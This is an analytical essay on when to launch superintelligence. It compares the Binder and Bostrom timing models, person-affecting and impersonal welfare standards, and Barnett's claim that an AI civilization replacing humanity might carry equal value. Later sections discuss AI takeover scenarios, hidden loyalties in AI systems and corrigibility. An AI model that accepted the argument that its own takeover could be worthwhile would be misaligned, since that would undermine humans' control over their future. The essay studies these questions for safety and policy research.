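The same reasoning applies to S2. In a footnote, MacAskill and Trammell point out that a world that has just avoided one catastrophe is probably one where catastrophes are likely, so its chances in later centuries are worse than average. A higher S1 can therefore come with a lower S2.

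MacAskill and Trammell also describe a case where the correlation is reversed. Nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computation can produce. If it can produce a great deal, AI may reach dangerous levels faster, but a civilization that survives could also achieve more with the same resources. The worlds most in need of saving would then have the highest potential. They think this effect is weaker but call the question debatable.

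### When the order reverses

Suppose the early launch has the higher S1. The late launch is still better overall if:

(S2 late × F late) / (S2 early × F early) > S1 early / S1 late

The right-hand side is the early launch's advantage in first-stage survival, 0.90 / 0.88 = 1.023 in the example. The left-hand side is the late launch's advantage in everything that follows a successful transition. If the late F is 30%, this is 0.27 / 0.20 = 1.35 and the late launch moves ahead, but at 20% it is only 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9 and the early launch stays ahead. The two dates tie when the late F is about 22.7%, so waiting would still be worthwhile if the later world were up to 9% worse than the early one.

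If the planner leaves out S2, the tie comes at a late F of 25.6%. For any late F between 22.7% and 25.6%, she would launch early when she should have waited, even though she included the quality of the later world and estimated it correctly.

When the late launch has the higher S1, the same inequality gives the largest loss of quality the planner should accept. For example, the 5.3% threshold in the earlier case is 1 − 90/95.

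The inequality contains only ratios, so the planner can compare the dates without knowing the absolute size of F. If she believes that F is 25% for an early launch and 30% for a late one, but the true figures are 2.5% and 3%, her estimates are ten times too high. She will still choose the right date, because she only needs to know that the later world would be about a fifth better.

Because the comparison uses ratios, equal differences in percentage points can have very different effects. Raising F from 25% to 30% improves it by 20%, while raising it from 70% to 75% improves it by about 7%. A late launch that lowers S1 from 95% to 90% needs a 5.6% improvement in what follows to compensate, but one that lowers it from 50% to 45% needs 11%.

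### A rule for choosing among all dates

To find the best date of all, the planner can ask whether one more year of waiting would raise or lower the expected value. Let *p* be the transition risk, the probability that a launch would cause a catastrophe, and suppose that it falls continuously at the rate *r*. The background hazard is *h*, and *d* is the discount rate, the fraction by which each year of delay reduces the weight given to the future. The yearly growth of conditional value is *v*. (If S2 also depends on the date, *v* has to include its growth as well.) The value of launching at time *t* is then proportional to:

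e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) × e^(*vt*) × e^(−*dt*)

The first two factors are the ones in Binder's model. The third and fourth are the changing quality of the later world and the discount for reaching it late.

One more year multiplies the first factor by roughly 1 − *h*, the third by 1 + *v* and the fourth by 1 − *d*. It also removes *rp* of transition risk, so the chance of a successful launch, 1 − *p*, grows by the fraction *rp* / (1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as these changes add up to a gain, and the best time to launch is when they cancel:

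*r* × *p* / (1 − *p*) = *h* + *d* − *v*

The left-hand side is the gain from another year of safety work, and the right-hand side is the loss from taking that year. When *d* and *v* are zero, this is Binder's rule.

The highest acceptable risk has the same form as in his model, *c* / (*r* + *c*), where *c* is the whole yearly cost *h* + *d* − *v* instead of the hazard alone. From a starting risk of *p*0, the wait is:

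*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln(*p*0 × (*r* + *c*) / *c*)

If this comes out negative, the risk is already acceptable and humanity should launch at once.

Suppose the background hazard is 0.2% a year, a launch today carries a 20% risk, and that risk falls by 10% a year. With the conversion Bostrom uses, this annual fall becomes a continuous rate *r* of −ln(0.9), or about 10.5%. The table gives the best date without discounting.

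| Yearly change in conditional value | Acceptable transition risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5% | already met | none |
| −2% | 17.3% | 1.4 years |
| −1% | 10.2% | 6.4 years |
| −0.5% | 6.2% | 11.1 years |
| 0 | 1.9% | 22.5 years |
| +0.1% | 0.9% | 29.0 years |
| +0.3% | no limit | as long as the rise lasts |

If each year of delay makes the later world 1% worse, the best wait falls from 22.5 years to 6.4. If the world after an immediate launch counts as 1, the expected value is 0.80 for launching now, 0.83 for launching after 6.4 years and 0.75 for launching after 22.5 years. A planner who overlooked the decline and waited 22.5 years would therefore do worse than if she hadn't waited at all, even though that wait gives the highest chance of avoiding catastrophe, 94%.

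The three terms on the right-hand side are interchangeable, so adding one percentage point to the background hazard or to the discount rate would also shorten the best wait to 6.4 years. Which discount rate to use, if any, is a separate question.

In the last row, the yearly loss from waiting is 0.2% − 0.3% = −0.1%. The gain from safety work is never negative, so waiting is better than launching for as long as the later world keeps improving at that rate. The improvement can't last forever, because an F of 25% that grew by 0.3% a year would reach the best feasible future after about 460 years. If the improvement stops after ten years, the transition risk is still 7%, and humanity should keep waiting until year 22.5 for safety alone. If it stops after forty years, the transition risk is down to 0.3%, and humanity should launch then.

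Changes in *v* can also create a second peak, for instance if a decade of political decay is followed by a decade of recovery.

### Why a constant value cancels

Conditional value affects the rule only through its yearly change, *v*. Its level doesn't appear because a value that is the same at every date cancels, as it did for Binder's single win-state.

In Bostrom's model, this nearly holds even when life before the launch counts too. He counts the remaining life-years of people alive today, with a yearly chance of death of 1 in 40 before a launch and 1 in 1,400 after a successful one. With no discounting and launch risk falling by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 18.6% if life after the launch is as good as life before it, 18.9% if it is twice as good, and 19.2% if it is a thousand times as good.

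The multiplier has a small effect because it applies only to the years after the launch. Once those years are much more valuable than the earlier ones, the earlier ones hardly matter and the multiplier cancels. Bostrom observes the same levelling off in the version of his model that includes discounting, although the quality weight has more influence there.

### Counting alignment progress twice

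Better alignment research lowers the transition risk and may also improve the world that follows, so it is easy to count the same progress twice, once in the probability of catastrophe and again in the value of the world afterwards.

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being aligned if humanity launches it now and a 90% chance if it launches later. At either date, an aligned system leads to a world worth 50% of the best feasible future and a misaligned one leads to a world worth nothing, so the expected values are 40% and 45%. Now suppose an analyst asks experts how good the world would be after each launch but forgets to tell them to assume that the system is aligned. They correctly answer 40% and 45%. The analyst mistakes these figures for F, multiplies them by the probabilities of alignment again, and gets 32% and 40.5%. This double counting raises the late launch's relative advantage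 from 12.5% to 27%.

An error of this size can change the decision. If there is a 15% chance that some other catastrophe strikes before the later date, the true value of waiting is 0.85 × 45%, or about 38%, so the early launch is better at 40%. With the analyst's figures, the late launch looks better, 34% to 32%. In the continuous rule, the same mistake doubles the left-hand side and lengthens the best wait in the example from 22.5 years to 29.

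Another form of double counting is harder to spot because both estimates can be right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note about which AI timelines offer people the most influence, represents the expected value of the future as the area of a rectangle. One side is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and the other is the value of the future. The note points out that many strategies extend both sides. The corner where the two extensions meet should be counted only once.

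The earlier formulas for existential and trajectory impact avoid this error. In the main example they give 0.072 × 0.25 = 0.018 and 0.792 × 0.05 = 0.0396, which add up to 0.0576, the full difference between the two dates. If the analyst multiplies the change in probability by the new F instead of the old one, the total is 0.0612. The extra 0.0036 is the corner counted a second time. The error is small here but grows when both changes are large.

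Alignment research might make a system less likely to kill everyone, which belongs in the risk term, and also better at helping people think through what they want, which belongs in F. To keep the two benefits separate, the planner can suppose for each date that the transition has gone well, and then ask how good the resulting world would be.

### Moving the boundary of catastrophe

Suppose that a launch at either of two dates, one early and one late, has an 80% chance of leading to a good world worth 50%, a 15% chance of a stagnant dictatorship worth 5%, and a 5% chance of extinction. Both dates have an expected value of 40.75%. An analyst counts the dictatorship as a catastrophe when she assesses the early launch, so she gives that launch an S of 80% and an F of 50%. For the late launch, she counts the dictatorship as survival, which raises S to 95%, but she still uses 50% as the value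 of a surviving world. The late launch now appears to be worth 47.5% and the early one 40%.

Either boundary would have worked if she had used it consistently. If the dictatorship counts as survival, S is 95% and F is 42.9% at both dates. If it counts as catastrophe, S is 80% and F is 50%, and the formula leaves out only the 0.75 points that the dictatorship contributes.

People are more likely to make this mistake when they take S from one source and F from another. Forethought's note on timelines divides futures by whether an AI takeover occurs, and it treats pandemics and great-power war as affecting the value of the future. MacAskill and Trammell count a pandemic that caused extinction as a failure to survive. Multiplying an S that already included pandemics by a value estimate from the note would count the same pandemics twice, and the error would be larger for whichever date had more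 of them.

MacAskill and Trammell also face a boundary problem. They define value as the difference that Earth-originating life makes to the universe. If aliens would otherwise have put distant galaxies to good use, an AI that takes over Earth and fills those galaxies with worthless structures makes the universe much worse. The value of the takeover is then far below zero instead of close to it, so by their definition it counts as survival with a terrible F, and preventing it would count as work on Flourishing. They reject this result because they don't want to strengthen the case for Flourishing just by relabelling, and they suggest measuring value from the baseline of such a takeover instead.

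They also admit that their boundary splits some natural categories. One AI takeover or human coup may count as a catastrophe while another, which leaves a little more of value, only lowers F. They considered dividing futures by whether humans remain in control, but that line is also blurry, and a future without human control isn't necessarily worth close to nothing. An unnatural boundary matters little when comparing dates, as long as it is the same for every date.

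### A case where the added value changed the amounts

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (Michael Dickens, 2021) models how fast donors should spend on AI safety, with and without a value for what remains after the transition. The model doesn't rank launch dates, because donors can't choose when AGI arrives, but they face a similar choice between acting early and waiting.

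The donors start with a fixed amount of capital. Each decade they spend some of it on safety research and invest the rest. AGI's arrival date and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain. If the donors have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and they can spend what is left on other good things, but otherwise everyone dies.

In an early draft, Dickens gave the leftover money no value, so the only aim was to minimize the probability of extinction. In the published version, survival is worth the logarithm of the leftover money. Both versions lead to the same main conclusion, that donors should spend faster if AGI is likely to come sooner, but they differ widely on how much. In the first, donors should spend a much larger share of their budget each decade, and in some conditions all of it. In the second, they should spend about 3% a year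 at the peak if the median date for AGI is around 2050, and about 5% if it is only a decade away.

Dickens changed the model because he thought the first version made the question trivial. If money can buy only safety research, donors should obviously spend a lot on it. Leaving out the later value made a large difference for someone deciding how much to give this year, though it did no harm for someone who wanted to know only whether timelines matter.

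The leftover money matters in this model because it depends on the donors' choice. Suppose they have 100 units of capital, and ignore investment returns. Spending 30 gives a 60% chance of survival, and spending 60 gives a 65% chance. To minimize the probability of extinction, they should spend 60. If survival is valued at the logarithm of the leftover money, spending 30 is worth 0.60 × ln(70), or 2.55, and spending 60 is worth 0.65 × ln(40), or 2.40, so they should spend 30.

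A critic could object that friendly AGI would secure an enormous future whether or not a few donors had money left. This means adding a large constant to the value of survival. With a constant of 100, spending 30 is worth about 62.5 and spending 60 about 67.4, so minimizing extinction gives the right answer again. Multiplying the value of survival by a constant at every date wouldn't affect the comparison, but adding one can, because it makes the part that varies a smaller share of the total. In this example, the donors should spend 60 if the added constant is more than about 3.

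## Deciding whose welfare the later value measures

The formulas so far treat the value of the later world as a single number, but people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about how good it is. Suppose that after one launch date, everyone alive today lives for many centuries in good health, and then civilization dies out peacefully. After another, everyone alive today dies of ordinary old age, and their descendants flourish for a billion years. The first date is better on a *person-affecting standard*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and the second is better on an *impersonal standard*, which counts everyone who might ever live.

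Each standard has some intuitive support. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody is worse off, so they seem to have wronged no one. Yet most people would think something had gone badly wrong if the present generation lived pleasantly and left an empty planet behind.

The standard also affects which events count as catastrophes. A plague that kills 97% of humanity is almost as bad as extinction for people alive today, but over a billion years it may be only a setback, because the survivors can rebuild. A takeover by a misaligned AI that keeps existing humans alive is worse on an impersonal standard, where nearly all value could be lost, than it is for those humans. Bostrom points out that misalignment might not kill everyone, and that on his person-affecting assumptions the maximum tolerable probability of misalignment could then be as high as 100%.

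### A choice between now and never

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing uses the person-affecting standard throughout and leaves the impersonal one for later work. In his simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), with some rounding. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as:

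(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

A second version adds the quality of life. Let *m*0 and *m*1 be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*0 and *q*1 the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better if:

*x* < 1 − (*q*0 × *m*1) / (*q*1 × *m*0)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the cutoff rises to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, to 99.7%. Quality makes little difference here because the extra centuries of life alone put the cutoff at 97%. It makes a large difference if the launch adds only 20 years of life. The cutoff is then 33% with no gain in quality, 67% if life is twice as good and 93% if it is ten times as good. The 97% figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would nearly abolish death from aging and that nothing else would.

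The cutoff also depends on death being the worst result. Some readers objected that a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude. The model cannot represent this because a failure counts as zero further years. If every failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the successful years are good, the cutoff would fall to about 49%.

### Choosing a date for people alive today

Most decisions are about when to launch, and for these Bostrom uses the life-years model described earlier. If the launch risk starts at *p*0 and falls at the rate *r*, the best wait with no discounting is:

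(1 / *r*) × ln[*p*0 × (*m*0 + *r*) / (*m*0 − *m*1)]

With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 9.4 years. The launch then carries a risk of 18.6%. Waiting longer would make it safer, but with each further year, 2.5% of the people it is supposed to save are lost.

On an impersonal standard, those deaths matter much less to the timing, because new people replace the dead and humanity goes on. The deaths still count, but they are far fewer than the future lives counted in *Astronomical Waste*. The relevant danger is the background hazard to humanity as a whole, which the earlier example put at 0.2% a year. With that hazard and the same falling launch risk, the highest acceptable risk is 1.9%, as before, and the best wait is about 31 years.

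| Launch | Risk at launch | Expected years left for a person alive today | Chance that humanity reaches the launch and survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 | 80% |
| After 31 years | 1.9% | 651 | 92% |

The 31-year wait gives humanity its best chance, but for people alive today it is worse than an immediate launch with a 50% risk of killing everyone, because more than half of them would die before the delayed launch. The risk that people alive today should accept is ten times as high as the risk that humanity should accept. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder found the same kind of gap between a self-interested government and humanity.

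The two standards differ more on when to launch if safety work is slow. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people alive today do best with an immediate launch, while the impersonal standard favors waiting about 110 years. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years for people alive today and 7.4 years under the impersonal standard. The dates are closer when progress is fast because the risk soon becomes small enough to justify launching under either standard.

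One reader worried that Bostrom's wait would never end, because a planner who repeats the calculation next year will find a new population with an average of 40 years left and might arrive at the same delay again. That would happen if safety work had stalled. If it has continued, the risk is down to 45% after a year and the best wait is 8.4 years, so the launch date is unchanged.

### How much a changing world matters

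Suppose each year of delay makes life after the launch 1% better or 1% worse. The same change has very different effects under the two standards.

| Yearly change in the later world | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's whole future |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 6.8 years | 15 years |
| None | 9.4 years | 31 years |
| +1% | 13.6 years | as long as the improvement lasts |

For people alive today, waiting already brings a loss of 2.5% a year from deaths. If the later world also gets worse by 1% a year, the total loss rises to 3.5%, an increase of less than half. For humanity as a whole, the same decline raises the loss from 0.2% to 1.2%, which is six times as much. If the later world instead improves by 1% a year, people alive today still lose 1.5% a year by waiting, so they have a reason to hurry, but for humanity as a whole the improvement more than offsets the 0.2% hazard.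 A planner who holds the person-affecting standard can therefore choose a reasonable date without knowing much about how the later world changes, while a planner who holds the impersonal standard can't.

The yearly change may differ between the standards. If a decade of delay would bring better schools and a fairer constitution to people not yet born, but little to anyone now living, the later world would be better by the impersonal standard and about the same by the person-affecting one.

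A case in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes it hard to ignore such improvements. A woman called Clare can conceive a child now who would have a disease and live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child without the disease who would live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, even though conceiving now wouldn't be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist and whose life would probably be well worth living.

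Changing the date of a launch would also change who meets whom and which children they have. On a strict person-affecting standard, a planner would therefore have no reason to prefer a date after which new people live to eighty over one after which different new people live to forty. To reject that conclusion, someone only has to think that if people are going to exist anyway, it is better for them to have good lives. She doesn't have to believe that we ought to create as many happy people as possible.

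### Diminishing returns to extra years

The 97% cutoff assumes that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. By the same reasoning, a coin flip that either doubles your remaining life or kills you would be a fair bet. Bostrom thinks few people would take it, even with a $10,000 bonus for winning. He therefore adds a model in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before:

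*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here *x* is the number of years, adjusted for quality and discounting, and γ measures how quickly returns diminish. At γ = 0, every year counts the same. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical value from studies in health economics. At that value, winning a coin flip would have to multiply a person's remaining years by about 2.6 for the bet to be fair, and the cutoff in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 93%.

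The effect on dates is modest. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch as before, and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model without diminishing returns is 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years with γ at 0.26, and to 7.7 and 9.0 years with γ at 0.15 and 0.35, the ends of the range he considers. The change is larger when safety work is slow. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice moves from an immediate launch to a wait of 4.4 years.

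### Priority to the worse off

Using an average of 40 remaining years hides how much people would disagree about how long to wait. Under Bostrom's undiscounted formula, someone with ten years left would want to wait about four months in the 50% example, while someone with sixty years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch, even if they are young.

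Policymakers sometimes use *prioritarian* weights, which count a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that such weights favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor gain most from one and are least able to wait. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He doesn't calculate how much earlier the launch should be.

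Giving extra weight to the worse off can make the launch earlier or later, depending on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are people with few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch comes sooner. If they are people who have lived few years so far, the young get extra weight and the launch comes later. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less.

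Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. This view would lead to a much later launch, because old people would have little to gain and young people could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and that a successful launch might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about whether anyone would want the thousandth year as much as the fiftieth.

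Bostrom's model probably understates how long the young would be willing to wait, because it gives everyone a constant chance of dying. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low mortality that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting until her risk of death starts to climb, which may take decades. In a footnote, Bostrom describes how launch could be repeatedly delayed if people like her always made the decision. Each generation of leaders would prefer to wait, and by the time waiting had become risky for them, a younger generation that also preferred to wait might have replaced them.

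### People who care about more than their own lives

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, several readers objected to the standard itself. Jan Kulveit argued that it counts only existing people and takes a very thin view of what is good for them. Real people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand.

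Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting standard correct all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth knowing because it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories share power. He also pointed out that the paper covers care for relatives. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel. He agreed that accounting for the desire that the world not end would require an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, which he had put off.

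In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the argument about relatives inadequate because it covers only people alive today. He can care about future generations, but they can't care about him in a way that pulls the date back. He suggests asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects the question to bewilder them rather than draw an answer of 95%, 20% or even 1%.

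Häggström has no survey to support this guess, but if he is right, Bostrom's correction for diminishing returns is far too small to explain it. γ would have to be about 0.997 instead of 0.26 for a person with 40 years left to refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for living to 1,000. Such a person more likely cares about something other than the length of her own life, or doesn't believe the offer.

How much people care about the distant future is disputed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked the plainest version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that nearly any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive stayed happy. Bostrom answered that governments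 spend far more on amenities for the living than on such plans. This spending shows that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but not that they give them no weight, as the person-affecting standard does.

A small weight on future generations moves the date a long way. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 50% example, they could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the launch risk would fall from 18.6% to 6.3%. Humanity's chance of getting through the transition would rise from 80% to 90%, close to the 92% maximum for any date. Near the date that is best for people alive today, a delay harms them only slightly and greatly benefits those who come later.

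The harshest critic on the forum compared the person-affecting standard to the outlook of someone who would kill others to stay alive. That is unfair to people who hold the standard sincerely, since they give every living person's interests equal weight. The critic argued more convincingly that if people in the Middle Ages had been able to stake humanity's survival on a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years, the gamble would have been worth taking under the model, and we would almost certainly not exist. Someone who holds the standard strictly has to say that our never existing would have been no loss to us.

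Häggström and others also criticize how Bostrom presents his results. Bostrom states the restriction to existing people in the title and again at the start of the conclusion, and he warns that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But one critic on the forum objected that some sentences, such as the comparison with surgery, read as verdicts on what is best overall. In the conclusion, Bostrom also tentatively advises moving quickly toward AGI and being prepared to slow down near the end. Häggström calls the restriction a "deniability clause". The calculations are sound as conditional results, but a government that also cares about later generations shouldn't rely on them for advice, because the best wait in the example is more than three times as long on the impersonal standard.

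The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. Häggström would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions it. Bostrom told Kulveit that a calculation can help a patient decide without taking the decision away from him, and that the consequences of a choice can be studied separately from who should make it. That separation is reasonable, but it means that an increase in life expectancy isn't by itself enough to permit anyone to take the risk on other people's behalf.

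### Certain deaths and shared risks

Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A reader on the forum used this to build an objection that compares two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% get 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now, so both rank above never launching in the model. Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the second leaves survivors who can have descendants.

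Bostrom answered that the 97% figure marks the risk up to which a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He said his later models include more of what matters. He added that killing a random share of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. Some egalitarians would also object to a lottery because it gives everyone the same chances but leaves them with extremely unequal results.

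His first answer is right about the 97% but, as the reader pointed out, it doesn't remove the problem, because the later models also end with a launch at some remaining risk. At 18.6%, the equivalent deal with certain deaths would kill about 1.5 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance helps less than it seems to, because a company that launches a system with a known 18.6% chance of killing everyone is also doing something to those people. The point about equality is stronger and gives a reason to prefer a shared risk to certain deaths. But it implies that extinction is better than partial survival because everyone fares equally badly, and few people would want to base the choice of a date on that.

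### Whether an AI civilization would count

The impersonal standard leads to a long wait only if an AI takeover would destroy most of the value of the future, and Matthew Barnett disputes that it would. He describes the usual case for delay as the claim that a catastrophe would destroy an astronomical amount of future value, combined with the claim that delaying AI makes such a catastrophe less likely. He accepts the first claim for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind. But AIs that replaced humanity might have experiences and preferences of their own and build a civilization across the galaxy. A utilitarian who counts welfare impartially has no reason to value that civilization less just because its members aren't human. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species rather than on utilitarianism.

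Barnett thinks an AI takeover would still be terrible for the people it killed. But those people also have the most to gain from developing AI quickly. Suppose a ten-year pause cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, and Barnett assumes that AI-driven medicine could have saved them. For a person alive today, the pause would then do much more harm than good.

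One critic accepted this calculation for anyone who gives future lives no weight, provided that a year's pause removes less than about one percentage point of risk, but he expected a larger reduction. In Bostrom's example, the first year of waiting removes five points, so people alive today should wait even on a person-affecting standard. Barnett's answer differs from Bostrom's because he starts with a much lower risk, and his figures also hold only if AI prevents every death from the first day.

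His claim about AI civilization is harder to assess. Barnett admits that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AIs won't be conscious, or that misaligned ones will cause great suffering, but he says people who favor delay rarely give evidence for either. His critics reply that he has no evidence for the opposite view. They add that people can judge the future only by their own values. Our children will share many of those values through inheritance and upbringing, while an AI that has taken power against our wishes probably won't. Barnett responds that every generation is replaced by another with somewhat different values, and that people will shape AIs through training and human data.

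Shared values are a good reason to prefer a human future, but the critics partly concede Barnett's point by appealing to them, since they are relying on what we care about and not on impartial welfare. A utilitarian can give a different answer, and needs to show only that an AI civilization would probably be less valuable than a human one, even if it had some value.

In the example with the 0.2% hazard, suppose a takeover leads to a future worth half as much as a human one on average, while any other catastrophe leaves nothing of value. The best wait falls from 31 years to about 25. If the AI future is worth 90% as much, the best wait is 9.4 years, the same as Bostrom's date for people alive today. An immediate launch is best only if the AI future is worth at least 96% as much. A utilitarian who is unsure whether AIs would have welfare at all could easily settle on an average well below 96%,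 which would give her an impartial reason to wait.

The average could also be higher than 100%. An AI civilization might use resources far more efficiently than humans would, and a modest chance that it was ten times as good would outweigh a large chance that it was worth nothing. On a strictly impartial standard, there would then be no reason to wait for alignment. Most people who favor delay would reject that conclusion. To reject it, they would need to give some weight to human survival or to the rights of people alive today, as Barnett says they already do.

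## Estimating how the quality of the later world depends on the date

On the impersonal standard, the best launch date can move by more than a decade if each year of delay makes the later world just 1% better or worse. Nobody can measure this yearly change, because the transition will probably happen only once. People can still list the ways the date might affect the later world, judge whether each favors an earlier or later date, and guess how strongly.

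### Time to prepare

If AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, people will have eight or eighteen more years of philosophy, science and political thought to draw on. Forethought counts this in favor of later dates in its note on AI timelines, and points out that researchers have only recently begun to study some of the main dangers in depth, including coups that use AI.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum post *Decoupling deliberation from competition* considers the problem of humanity losing value through bad deliberation about as important as AI alignment, but guesses that the problem gets between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. If so, even a few more years of work might achieve a lot, because nobody has done the easy parts yet.

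Institutions would also have longer to adapt. Forethought expects *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from matching people to far exceeding them, to be slower if it happens later. Governments would then get earlier warning of each problem and could use AI to help solve it. This helps most with dangers that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as pandemics, and least with the slow corruption of people's values.

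An early launch also makes hasty lock-in more likely. People might hand control to AI systems whose values somebody chose in a hurry, or let whoever reaches space first keep what they find. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill guesses that large-scale space settlement may start only a few years after governments realize it is coming. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use are in space, so a bad rule for allocating them could waste most of the future's value.

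Societies could also avoid this without waiting, by making new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, as MacAskill suggests. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, and the countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, started with interim agreements and began renegotiating them five years later. If the first decisions after a launch really are temporary, an early launch does less harm to the later world, so there is less to gain from delay.

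### How deep the alignment goes

First-stage survival includes any launch that avoids catastrophe, however it does so. MacAskill distinguishes between *control*, where an AI can't do serious harm even if it tries, *corrigibility*, where it lets people correct it or shut it down, and *value-alignment*, where it wants to do good. A dictator could use a perfectly corrigible system to stay in power forever, while a value-aligned system might argue with him or refuse. MacAskill compares this to the difference between a president with cronies and one with advisers of good character.

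Value-alignment could also make a failure less bad. An AI that takes over but cares somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth while it uses the rest of the solar system and beyond. A planner who gives every catastrophe the same value will miss this effect.

More time should help researchers work out what an AI ought to value. MacAskill thinks a good method of moral reasoning is an easier target than a good set of values, because an AI with a slightly wrong method may correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them. But he doubts that companies will build systems that reason this way. They want predictable products that don't say controversial things, and a delay wouldn't change that. Fear of losing control gives them another reason to prefer obedient systems. A later, safer launch might reduce that fear and leave them freer to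 aim for good values.

Delay could also make alignment shallower. Today's systems learn from human writing before anyone trains them to act, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people care about. Forethought warns that a later system might come from a different method, such as training from scratch to win strategy games, and would be much harder to give human goals. Depth of alignment is therefore a reason to wait only if researchers will still know how to shape the later system.

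### Who ends up in power

A sudden takeoff could give one company or government a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A small group within it might then seize power. MacAskill describes systems that are loyal to one leader rather than an institution, systems with hidden loyalties, and groups that keep the best tools for strategy and cyberwar to themselves. Governments can reduce the danger by testing for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and giving several branches of government oversight. These safeguards take time to set up, which favors a later launch.

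The influence of authoritarian states is a reason to prefer an earlier transition. Western companies now lead in AI, and the United States controls much of the chip supply chain. By 2045, China may make its own advanced chips and have the leading AI companies. Forethought adds that a late takeoff is more likely to depend on building chips and factories quickly, which China may do better. It considers authoritarian influence the main reason why a much later transition would lead to a worse world.

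This argument assumes that the political difference between the two countries will last for twenty years. The United States could become less democratic by then, and MacAskill himself warns that even a democracy could turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labor. Still, a planner who expects China to remain authoritarian has reason to worry about a late date.

Each year before the launch also brings a risk of war or pandemic. A disaster that killed billions of people without ending civilization wouldn't appear in the survival terms, but the survivors might have fewer democracies and trust each other less. Their future would then be worse even after a safe launch.

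### Work that can be done afterwards

Some preparation may not need to happen before the transition. If an aligned AI can do twenty years of moral philosophy in a few months, waiting for humans to do it first gains little. Early human work matters most for decisions people will make before the AI can help, such as who controls the system and what it should value.

In the earlier example, waiting ten years raised conditional value from 25% to 30%. Suppose that AI advisers could provide four of those five percentage points within a year of an early launch, and that there is a 50% chance the important decisions will still be unmade by then. The early launch then has an expected conditional value of 27%, so waiting improves the later world by 11% instead of 20%.

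But AI advice helps only if people want it. MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely on it too little than too much, because officials distrust it or have rules against using it. The leaders who most need to reconsider their goals may be the least willing to ask for advice. Progress in institutions is harder to postpone than progress in theory, because good institutions would make leaders listen.

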